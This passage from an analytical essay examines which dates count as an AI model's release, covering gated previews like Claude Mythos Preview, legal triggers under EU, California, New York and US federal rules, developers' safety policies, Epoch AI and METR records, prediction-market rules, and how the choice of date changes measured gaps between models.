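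This is a good reply for widely shared software, because a repair to an operating system helps everyone who installs it. It is weaker for a hospital or town council that runs its own unusual software, which no partner has a reason to examine. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had places for about 200, or at most one in a thousand. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited three months for access to Mythos 5.

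OpenAI made a related criticism in April, a week after the Mythos announcement, saying it didn't think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred to admit people by objective checks, automated where possible. That would be fairer to small organisations, but OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users at first. The companies disagreed mainly about how many people to admit and how to choose them. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach by letting security teams apply for access to Mythos 5.2. It also uses that model in Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests repairs, so customers can get some of the benefits without controlling the model directly.

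Gating also reduces outside scrutiny. *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026), by the consultancy SingerLewak, pointed out in April that outsiders could only partly test Anthropic's strongest claims, because many of the flaws were still confidential while maintainers repaired them. Public access would have let independent researchers run their own tests, though those flaws would have remained confidential.

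Some outsiders did test Claude Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute found it "a step up over previous frontier models", according to the summary in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* quotes researchers who could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, but who found that it could attack a small, poorly defended system by itself once someone had given it access. These tests are a fair answer to the charge that nobody could check Anthropic's work, but Anthropic still decided who could do the checking, which makes them a weaker answer to the wider complaint.

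SingerLewak noted reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview involving an outside supplier, and said that Anthropic had not explained exactly how it happened or whether any of the model's output had been exposed. If the reports are correct, a few people used the model without being vetted by Anthropic, so "vetted organisations only" describes the policy more accurately than it describes who had access.

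Finally, calling a model too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. Epoch AI collected results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to test the suspicion that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. It concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits, which means turning known flaws into working attacks. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. These assessments make publicity unlikely to be the whole explanation for restricting Mythos, though it may still have been a motive, because a company can benefit from announcing a real danger. Publicity explains even less about GPT-5.6, whose developer complained about the restriction in the launch announcement.

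## Which date triggers legal duties and company safety commitments?

The main laws on advanced AI models can treat a gated preview as a release, because none of them uses general availability as the deciding event. The EU's AI Act applies when a developer places a model on the market. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a safety report when a developer "deploys" a model. A US executive order of June 2026 offers the government up to 30 days with a model before chosen partners receive it.

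| Stage | EU AI Act: "placing on the market" | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027: "deploy" | US executive order: release to "other trusted partners" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Usually doesn't count, but can | Doesn't count, though large developers have separate duties | Doesn't count |
| Outside safety testing | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count if evaluation is the main purpose | Unclear |
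| Gated preview | Counts once a customer or partner in the EU has access | Counts if partners mainly use the model for their own work | Counts |
| Paid launch | Counts if it includes the EU | Counts | Probably counts if no partners had the model earlier |

### Placing a model on the EU market

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines placing a model on the market as "the first making available" of it on the EU market. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. The supply doesn't have to be open to everyone, so giving a single European bank access under an early-access contract could count as placing the model on the market.

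The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers give nine examples of placing a model on the market, including opening an API, putting the model in a chatbot or mobile app, and copying it onto one customer's own computers. Whichever happens first in the EU sets the date. By this test, Claude 3 Opus reached the EU market through the API on 4 March 2024, 71 days before it reached the EU through the website, although the AI Act's rules for these models didn't yet apply.

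A developer can fall under the Act even if it leaves the EU off its list of supported countries. If it supplies a model to an American company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market. The original developer is responsible for the model unless it had clearly ruled out European use, in which case the American company takes on the developer's duties.

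The date a gated preview is placed on the EU market depends on where the partners are. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited three months for Mythos 5, but if a private European organisation received it sooner, that earlier access would have set the date. Several of Anthropic's first Glasswing partners are American companies with large European operations. If their European staff used Mythos Preview for commercial work, Anthropic may have placed it on the EU market in April 2026, even without admitting any European companies.

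Internal use is harder to classify. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, exempts a developer's own model if the internal work isn't essential for providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as market placement if either condition fails. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Dublin would probably have placed it on the market, even if no one outside the company had prompted it.

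A more common case is a model that writes code or generates training data for another model on sale in Europe. That work contributes to a product, but it may not be essential, because the developer might have used an older model or more programmers instead. Neither the recital nor the guidelines settle how much the availability of such alternatives matters.

The recital adds that models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This might mean that the exemption for internal work doesn't cover them at all, or only that they must meet whatever obligations apply after market placement. The sentence comes straight after the exemption and gives the models' potential harm as its reason, which favours the first reading. But under the same recital, developers' obligations start at market placement.

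Giving a model to outside safety testers probably doesn't count as placing it on the market under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are marketed, and an unpaid evaluation by a government institute is unlikely to be a commercial supply. The case is less clear when a business tries a model in its daily work, even if the developer calls the business a tester.

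### EU duties that begin before release

For the largest models, the first deadline can fall before training begins. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the number of operations before the main training run, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. It also expects them to start assessing and reducing systemic risks when that run begins.

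This early duty still depends on the developer's plans for Europe. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the notification as one for models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that intends to keep a model for its own research could argue that the duty does not apply, at least until the internal work becomes essential to a product.

The date a model is placed on the market also determines how long its developer has to comply. Obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. If it had supplied the model commercially to one European customer in July, it could have claimed almost two extra years to comply.

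An early version could be enough for that claim, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model. Google's March, May and June versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore share one date if they came from the same run, and so would Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This approach suits a regulator that wants continuous responsibility for a model, but it is less useful for measuring when the public gained an ability added through later training.

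All of this is the Commission's interpretation, set out in guidelines that aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that relies on another date would have to be ready to defend it in court.

### What the public summaries record

The Act could eventually give researchers official European release dates. Developers must publish a summary of each model's training data, and the summary form includes the date the model was placed on the market. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* that the summary is due as soon as a developer places a new model on the market.

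The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, looked for these summaries when enforcement began in August 2026. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that it found 39 and gives a preliminary count of 20 missing, which would be about a third of the total. The lab graded 38 of the 39, mostly giving them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

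Many of its complaints were about data. For instance, no developer named the specific websites it had collected text from. But several of the problems also affect anyone looking for dates:

- Google published one document for a broad "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", which makes it difficult to match a date to a model.
- Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often showed different dates of market placement.
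- OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for Sol, the strongest model in that series.
- The group found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

The group also had trouble finding the documents. It found the pages for Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident, and OpenAI's document was on a general help page about the AI Act.

OpenAI may not have broken any rule by leaving out Sol. AIAL acknowledges that one summary might cover both models if OpenAI developed Sol from Luna and the differences were small enough. The group plans to treat such models as separate in future because both are leading models with systemic risk. Its count of 20 missing summaries therefore depends partly on what counts as one model, and the true number could be lower under the Commission's broad definition.

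The date in each summary is for the EU, so it could be months later than the American launch. It could also be earlier than general availability if a European partner used the model in a gated preview. Even with a complete set of summaries, a researcher who recorded these dates as "release dates" would be mixing different events.

### Deploying a model in California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define "deploy" in the same words. A developer deploys a model by letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Access for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model doesn't count. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

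A developer must publish a transparency report on such a model before deploying it or at the same time. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. An ordinary paid launch clearly requires a report, and so does a gated preview in which customers use the model in their work.

Claude Mythos Preview is an example, assuming it was above the computing threshold. Anthropic's partners were using it mainly to find flaws in their own software rather than to evaluate the model, so by that reasoning Anthropic deployed it no later than 7 April 2026. SB 53 allows a system card to serve as the transparency report, and the card Anthropic published that day includes details the law requires, such as a way to contact the company, the type of output the model produces and the restrictions on its use. Anthropic may have treated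 the preview as a deployment, or it may include these details in every card.

The definition works less well for trusted testers who are also users. OpenAI gave artists early access to Sora partly to get feedback, and the artists made videos they hoped to show people. If a developer did the same with a model covered by SB 53, someone would have to decide whether the developer's purpose or the testers' was primary, because the definition doesn't specify whose purpose counts.

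Neither law defines "third party", so it also isn't clear who counts as one. Google had already agreed to buy Wiz when Wiz got early use of Gemini 4 Argon to look for vulnerabilities. If Wiz was part of the same group by then, Google could argue that the model hadn't left the company, though this would make little difference to the people whose software Wiz was examining.

The transparency report must give the model's "release date", but "release" isn't one of the 12 terms SB 53 defines. If a developer starts a gated preview in March and plans to open the model to everyone in May, its report is due in March and could give either the March date or the planned May date, which may change. Release dates in two companies' reports might therefore not be comparable, even if both companies followed the law.

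Updates create a similar problem. A "substantially modified version" needs a new report, and large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. One company might report an update that another would treat as routine, so a database built from these reports would show more releases for the stricter company.

Internal use isn't deployment under either law, but large developers still have to manage its risks. In California, they must consider their risk assessments before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. Besides the quarterly summaries, they must report critical safety incidents, including those during internal use, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests, so state officials could learn about a model before its release without the public ever finding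 out when.

New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state. A large developer training such a model in New York would therefore need the statement before anyone outside the company had access.

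That statement won't show when a model was released, though. Under the New York State Senate's text, it identifies the company, its main owners and the people officials should contact. The company normally renews it every two years and could introduce several models between filings.

### The 30-day window for the US government

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", as quoted in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. This is easy to misread as 30 days before the model's public launch. The word "other" implies that the government is itself one of the trusted partners.

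The public may therefore wait much longer than 30 days after officials receive a model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that a general launch typically follows the partner stage. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders on 28 October 2026, 13 days before its wider launch. If officials had used the full 30 days before that, they would have had Carbon from 28 September, 43 days before general availability. The actual gap could be shorter, because 30 days is a maximum.

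The order applies only to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The government also helps choose the trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release. But ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer could reasonably conclude that refusing early access would be risky, even if the law allows it to refuse.

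Officials had until 1 August to design the detailed framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised it in August but not published it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to read it. Outsiders also can't tell whether a safety tester such as METR counts as a trusted partner. If METR does, a week of its testing could end the government's window well before any customer has the model.

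Internal use doesn't affect the 30-day period. A developer's staff could use a model for six months before officials saw it, and the government would still get everything the order envisages.

### Anthropic's risk reports and 24 February

Developers' own safety rules also have triggers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to publishing regular risk reports that cover all the models the public can use at the time. A report must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". If Anthropic later releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must publish an analysis of what has changed.

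On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report and the third version of this policy. It gave its staff access to Claude Mythos Preview the same day. The most capable model in the report was Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public.

When the system card came out in April, people noticed the shared date and asked whether the report should have included Mythos. They also asked whether Anthropic had delayed internal use to keep the model out of the report, and whether the previous version of the policy would have allowed staff to use it.

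Anthropic's policy requires the report to cover an internal model when the company "determines" that the model adds significant risk, and it may not have known enough about Mythos to reach that conclusion by 24 February. The model had only just entered wide internal use, and Anthropic's decision to restrict it was based on hacking abilities that the company said it found in testing.

But Anthropic already had some reason for concern, or it wouldn't have held a 24-hour review before letting staff use Mythos widely. That review covered possible damage to the company's own systems, a risk that was presumably lower with public models. Passing the review could have persuaded Anthropic that the added risk wasn't significant. Still, readers would have benefited from a sentence in the report saying that an unusually capable model was in testing.

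Anthropic's later analysis doesn't settle whether Mythos met the policy's test for an internal model. In April, Anthropic judged the overall risk from misaligned models to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be effectively similar to before. With six more weeks of evidence, the company might still have argued that Mythos didn't meet the test. Someone who put more weight on its hacking abilities could reasonably disagree.

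The suspicion about timing is weaker. If Anthropic had wanted to keep Mythos out of the report, it could have avoided the coincidence by waiting until 25 February to give staff access. Giving access on the same day left the order of events unclear, which makes a deliberate manoeuvre less likely, although it doesn't show that the two decisions were unrelated.

Outsiders don't know which happened first on 24 February, whether Anthropic had set the publication date in advance, or whether it formally considered including Mythos. It is also unresolved whether the earlier policy would have allowed the internal launch.

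Anthropic published its analysis 42 days later, when it gave Mythos to its partners. It seems to have counted that gated preview as a release under its policy. If it had kept the model internal, it would not have had to publish anything about it until the next risk report, and then only if it decided that Mythos added significant risk.

### How OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies compare

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework bases its requirements more on how capable a model is. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before deployment. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. The framework covers frontier models that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, and can cover an AI agent that only staff use if the agent substantially advances the state of the art.

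Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, Google DeepMind reviews the case for a model's safety before "external launches" if the model has reached one of the company's critical capability levels. For levels concerning AI research, it extended the reviews to large-scale internal deployments. On an ordinary reading of both frameworks, giving a model to outside partners is external, so a gated preview would count.

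The policies could have led to different dates for a model like Mythos Preview. OpenAI's policy might have covered it from 24 February, because staff were using it as an agent and it was well ahead of earlier models. Google DeepMind's would have required a review of the internal launch only if the model had reached a critical level for AI research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos hadn't crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating that research. If Google DeepMind had reached the same conclusion about its own critical level, it could have waited until just before 7 April to review the model.

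## Which date do databases, evaluators and prediction markets record?

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models and gives almost all of them a "publication date", defined as "the publication, announcement, or release date of the model". The date can therefore refer to any of three events. When Epoch knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and when it knows only the year, it enters 1 July.

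A loosely defined date is good enough for studying trends in AI development, which is the database's main purpose. Many of the models came from research papers and never became products. Using the announcement date instead of the launch date hardly affects a comparison of the computing power developers use for training now and ten years ago, though it matters a great deal for measuring how long the public waited.

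### When Epoch AI gives two dates

In a separate table of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI adds a "version release date" for most versions of a model. The two dates often match. These are some of the models for which they don't (xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models):

| Model | Publication date | Version release date | Difference in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 |
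| Grok-2, December version | 13 August 2024 | 12 December 2024 | 121 |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May version | 15 February 2024 | 14 May 2024 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February version | 11 December 2024 | 5 February 2025 | 56 |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 9 April 2025 | 51 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 29 February 2024 | −4 |

For GPT-2 and o3, the dates are the announcement and the public release, so the difference is how long the public waited, although OpenAI changed o3 in the meantime. Not every difference in the column measures such a wait.

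Epoch also lists an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, that programmers could use through the API from 11 December 2024, the publication date. The 56 days measure how long Google took to release a later version, while people were already using an earlier one. Gemini 1.5 Pro has three versions, from February, May and September 2024, all with the same publication date, so its "wait" is 0, 89 or 222 days depending on which version a researcher picks. The date for Grok-2 also belongs to an update, which came out four months after the original.

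The Grok 3 date is for the version "grok-3-beta", which Epoch lists as available through an API. The 51 days therefore don't show whether users of xAI's own chatbot waited, or for how long.

Epoch lists Claude 3 Opus as released before it was published, probably because Anthropic puts a date in each model's technical name. The date in the name of Opus is 29 February 2024, four days before the launch. Epoch usually corrects for this. For example, the name of Claude Opus 4.5 contains 1 November 2025, but Epoch gives its release date as 24 November. Release dates taken from model names can therefore be weeks too early.

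Databases also contain ordinary mistakes. Epoch gives Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite a publication date of 5 February 2024 and a release date of 5 February 2025. Google didn't present the Gemini 2.0 series until December 2024, so someone almost certainly typed the wrong year. A program that subtracted one date from the other would show a 366-day delay before public release.

### One date per model in the trend data

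Epoch AI gives each model a single release date to chart how fast the best models are improving. For o3 it uses 16 April 2025. That is the right choice because its o3 score is for the version OpenAI released in April, not the one it announced in December 2024.

Some of the other dates are harder to explain. Epoch dates a model it calls "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" to 25 January 2024, although its table of versions includes one from 6 November 2023. It dates the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, six days after Google opened the model to the public. That date matches none of the four possible release dates in the dispute over Google's missing safety report. Epoch may be using the date of whichever version supplied the test results.

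Errors of this size have little effect on the trend. Epoch estimates that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the score rises by about a quarter of a point in six days, far less than the uncertainty in most of the scores. But six days is almost half of the 13 days between GPT-5.6's limited preview and its public release, so a date with that much error is useless for measuring such a short preview.

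Epoch also uses release dates to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. It would have averaged six if Epoch had required the open model to score higher, rather than also accepting scores too close to tell apart.

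Epoch wrote that release dates "are observed without uncertainty", which is fair if it means that people know which day a version went on sale. But someone still has to choose which event counts as the release, and for a closed model the possible events can be months apart. Because Epoch generally uses the public launch, the four-month gap measures how far open models trail what people can already buy. Open models may trail closed developers' best internal models by much more, and Epoch acknowledges that these developers sometimes hold back their most capable models.

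### Models the public can't use

Epoch's database also records whether people can download each model, call it through an API, or use it only on a website or in an app. The remaining category, "Unreleased", means "there is no way for the public to access the model".

Epoch gives release dates to some models it labels "Unreleased". DeepMind's Gopher, for instance, has a version release date of 8 December 2021, which can only be the day DeepMind published its research. Epoch also labels Grok 4 Heavy "Unreleased", although it lists the version as a "web app". If the public could use that app, the model belongs in the website category, where Epoch puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

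None of these categories fits a gated preview. Claude Mythos Preview counts as unreleased under Epoch's definition, even though about 50 organisations were using it in April 2026.

Epoch's trend data seem to follow the same logic. They have no entry for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The first model of its class is Claude Fable 5, dated 9 June, when Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was making it available to the general public. All three GPT-5.6 models are dated 9 July, when OpenAI released them to everyone, rather than 26 June, when the preview began. Gemini Ultra has no entry for either December 2023, when Google announced it, or February 2024, when Google began selling it. Its absence may have nothing to do with access, since Epoch gives an ECI score only to models with enough public test results.

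Epoch AI is less strict in its analysis of cybersecurity benchmarks, where it describes the version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April as the released one. It estimated that this version was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. April is the right date for that purpose because the partners were using the model to find flaws. If Epoch had used the June release of Fable 5 instead, the estimated lead would have been about two months shorter, and that public version had safeguards that blocked much of this work.

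The same analysis shows why it matters which version a date refers to. Two versions of Mythos Preview circulated among testers, an early one from partway through development and a much stronger one from April. The early version was about as good at cybersecurity as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some people compared that version with GPT-5.5 and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, which was correct for the early version.

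Epoch AI's list of the largest models covers "publicly disclosed" models, whether or not they have been released, that it thinks took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The list has 33 models, including Gemini Ultra, which has no date there, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Including unreleased models makes sense because the list is meant to show how many developers have trained models on this scale, though it misses any that developers have kept secret.

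By contrast, the independent reference page *Google DeepMind Gemini* has a field for the public release date, and gives 6 December 2023 for Gemini Pro and 8 February 2024 for Ultra. Separate dates are more useful than a single date for the Gemini family, which would be two months wrong for one of the two models.

Amazon, which sells access to many developers' models, does the opposite with gated previews. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* gives the model a "launch date" of 7 April 2026 but lists it as available only as a gated research preview. Amazon has a practical reason to record that date rather than the date of public access, because it promises not to retire the model before 7 April 2027, a year after launch, and the companies that rely on that promise already have access.

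### METR's time horizons

METR tracks AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR publishes a result once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. The date of a result is therefore a poor guide to when the model came out, as comparing METR's log with Epoch's release dates shows.

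| Model | Release | METR added its result | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |

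A METR evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR first works out how to get the best performance from the model on a small set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and people check suspicious results for cheating. METR published its o3 results on the day OpenAI released the model, so it almost certainly started before the release. For other models, the delay depends partly on whether METR had early access and how busy it was. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the best models. When it last updated the page, in May 2026, it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

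METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model, and added the result on 8 May, when the public still couldn't use the model. METR either made an exception to its policy or takes "public" to mean that people know the model exists. The second reading is reasonable because METR gives priority to evaluations that help people judge the risks of AI acting on its own, and a model can pose such risks while only its developer and a few partners are using it.

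METR discusses its trend by model release date, but its explanation of the chart doesn't define a release. Most models have only one obvious date, but Mythos Preview has at least three: 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got it; 7 April, when partners did; and 9 June, when the public got a comparable model.

The April date is the closest to an ordinary release, but it isn't ideal for this result because METR tested an early version and Anthropic's partners received a later one. If the later version was better at METR's tasks, as Epoch found it was at cybersecurity, plotting the early result in April would make progress look a little slower than it was. A bigger problem with this measurement is the limited range of the tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

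### What a prediction market has to specify

On prediction markets and forecasting sites like Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, people forecast events such as new model releases. Database maintainers can revise a date later, but these sites have to settle each question by a deadline, and on some of them users win or lose money on the result. Each question therefore needs a rule for what counts as a release.

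A model's recorded release date can depend as much on the rule used as on the developer's behaviour. The table applies three invented rules to past launches and shows the first day each model would have counted as released.

| Model | Selected outsiders can use it | Anyone can use it or join a waitlist | Anyone in a supported country can use it, free or paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 6 February 2023 | 21 March 2023 | 10 May 2023 |
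| Sora | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 9 December 2024 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Never | Never |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 |

Suppose forecasters had been asked whether Google would release Bard by the end of March 2023. The answer would have been yes if a closed test or an open waitlist counted as a release, and no if Bard had to be available without a waitlist. Two forecasters who expected Google to do the same things could have given opposite answers because they had read different rules.

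A rule that excludes closed tests is easier to enforce because anyone can check whether a product is open to the public by trying to use it, whereas outsiders often have to rely on the developer to know who is in a private test. Counting an open waitlist as a release is also easy to enforce, but it makes the forecast less informative because a developer can open a waitlist quickly and then admit almost nobody for months.

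Paid access should usually count as a release, since anyone can check it and the company doesn't choose who subscribes. A question about when most people will have a model would also have to require access for free accounts.

Even a careful rule about access leaves other points open to dispute. OpenAI stopped creating new Sora accounts on launch day, so someone who had bet against a release that day could have pointed out that they couldn't get in. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 but was suspended at the end of the month. A question on whether Anthropic would release it "by 30 June" would have resolved to yes, and one on whether it would be "available on 30 June" would have resolved to no. For Mythos Preview, a rule would also have to specify whether Fable 5 counts as the same model.

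A release is hardest to date when nobody recognises it at the time. If a prediction market had covered whether the public would be able to use GPT-4 by the end of February 2023, the only sensible answer on 1 March would have been no. Two weeks later, Microsoft revealed that people had been using an early version of GPT-4 in Bing since 7 February. Those who had bet on yes would then have had a good argument, but the market would already have paid those who bet on no.

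## How much does the choice of date change a measured lag?

A researcher can date every model two months late and still measure the gaps between them correctly. Errors appear when some models are dated later than others. Suppose two models reached the same stage some days apart, and a researcher dates the earlier model d1 days too late and the later model d2 days too late. Then:

measured gap = true gap + (d2 − d1)

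Suppose a developer's staff start using one model on 1 March and its successor on 1 July, 122 days later. A researcher measuring that gap may have to use other dates.

| Dates the researcher uses | d1 | d2 | Measured gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use for both models | 0 | 0 | 122 |
| Public launch for both, each 60 days after internal use | 60 | 60 | 122 |
| Public launch for both, 10 days after internal use for the earlier model and 60 for the later | 10 | 60 | 172 |
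| Internal use for the earlier model, public launch 60 days after internal use for the later | 0 | 60 | 182 |
| Public launch 60 days after internal use for the earlier model, internal use for the later | 60 | 0 | 62 |

The measured lag between two models stays the same if both are dated at the same stage of release and took equally long to reach it from the previous stage, but it changes if those delays differ or if the models are dated at different stages. The correct lag is the one at the stage being studied. For a study of what people could buy, the right date is the public launch rather than the start of internal use.

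Under this rule, the effect of the dates varies considerably across published findings about open-weight models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI and Anthropic supplied most of the dates and scores but did not recalculate the lags.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in early 2026 depends on when a closed model counts as significantly better. Epoch repeatedly re-estimated every model's score on its capabilities index from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these runs. This test is generous, and requiring the open model's main score to be higher raises the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between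 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch allowed for uncertainty in the scores but treated the release dates as certain. OpenAI's o3 shows how much the choice of date can matter. It scored 147.3. The first open model to score higher appears to be Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, at 148.2. Epoch gives two dates for each model.

| Date for Kimi K2.5 | Days after o3's release (16 April 2025) | Days after o3's announcement (20 December 2024) |
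|---|---|---|
| Version release, 27 January 2026 | 286 | 403 |
| Publication, 2 February 2026 | 292 | 409 |

The choice of date for o3 changes the lag by 117 days, and the choice for Kimi K2.5 changes it by six. The lag also depends on the scores. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model released on 1 December 2025, scored 146.5. If it had scored one point more, it would have passed o3 before Kimi K2.5 did, and the lag from o3's release would have been 229 days instead of 286. A one-point error in a score could therefore change the lag by 57 days, about half as much as the choice between o3's two dates.

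I think 286 days is the better measure of how long open developers took to catch up with o3, because Epoch scored the version that OpenAI released in April. Nobody knows what the December version would have scored on the index, so it's unclear whether Kimi K2.5 matched it. The 403 days measure only the time from OpenAI's December announcement until an open model matched the April version.

Epoch's average is much shorter than 286 days, partly because its test is generous and partly because Epoch counts from a later date. It starts from the last day on which closed developers had nothing significantly better than the open model. Kimi K2.5 beat o3, so Epoch counts that model's lag from some time after o3's release.

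The choice between announcement and release dates also affects the average less than the o3 example suggests. Epoch gives the same publication and release date for each of the leading closed models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so using one instead of the other would hardly change the four-month average.

Switching to internal dates could change the average lag much more. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before its partners did. If every closed developer had held its models that long, and open developers had published theirs immediately, open developers would have been about five and a half months behind instead of four. But open developers presumably test their models before publishing them too. If they also took 42 days, the delays would cancel and the lag would still be four months.

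The choice of date also affects how to interpret changes in the lag. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was an average of three months. The rise to four could mean that open developers fell further behind. It could also mean that closed developers began releasing their models a month sooner after finishing them, even if open developers were no further behind. If closed developers have instead begun holding models back for longer, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, open developers have fallen behind by more than the extra month.

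Epoch gives two other reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because open developers concentrate more on the public tests. Closed developers also hold some models back, and the measured lag can't include models that are never released, because they have no release date.

### How long does a model stay in the lead?

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed at the top of its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. None of the 17 models that have led since then lasted 100 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, 98 days from 17 December 2024. That lead must have ended on 25 March 2025, when Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public.

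One model's lead ends on the day the next one's begins, so moving that date lengthens one lead and shortens the other by the same number of days. The table shows this for four consecutive leaders, from o1-mini's release on 12 September 2024 until o3-pro took the lead on 10 June 2025.

| Dates used | o1-mini | o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's | 96 days | 98 days | 22 days | 55 days |
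| o1 dated 5 December 2024 | 84 | 110 | 22 | 55 |
| o3 dated by its announcement | 96 | 3 | 0 | 172 |
| Both changes | 84 | 15 | 0 | 172 |

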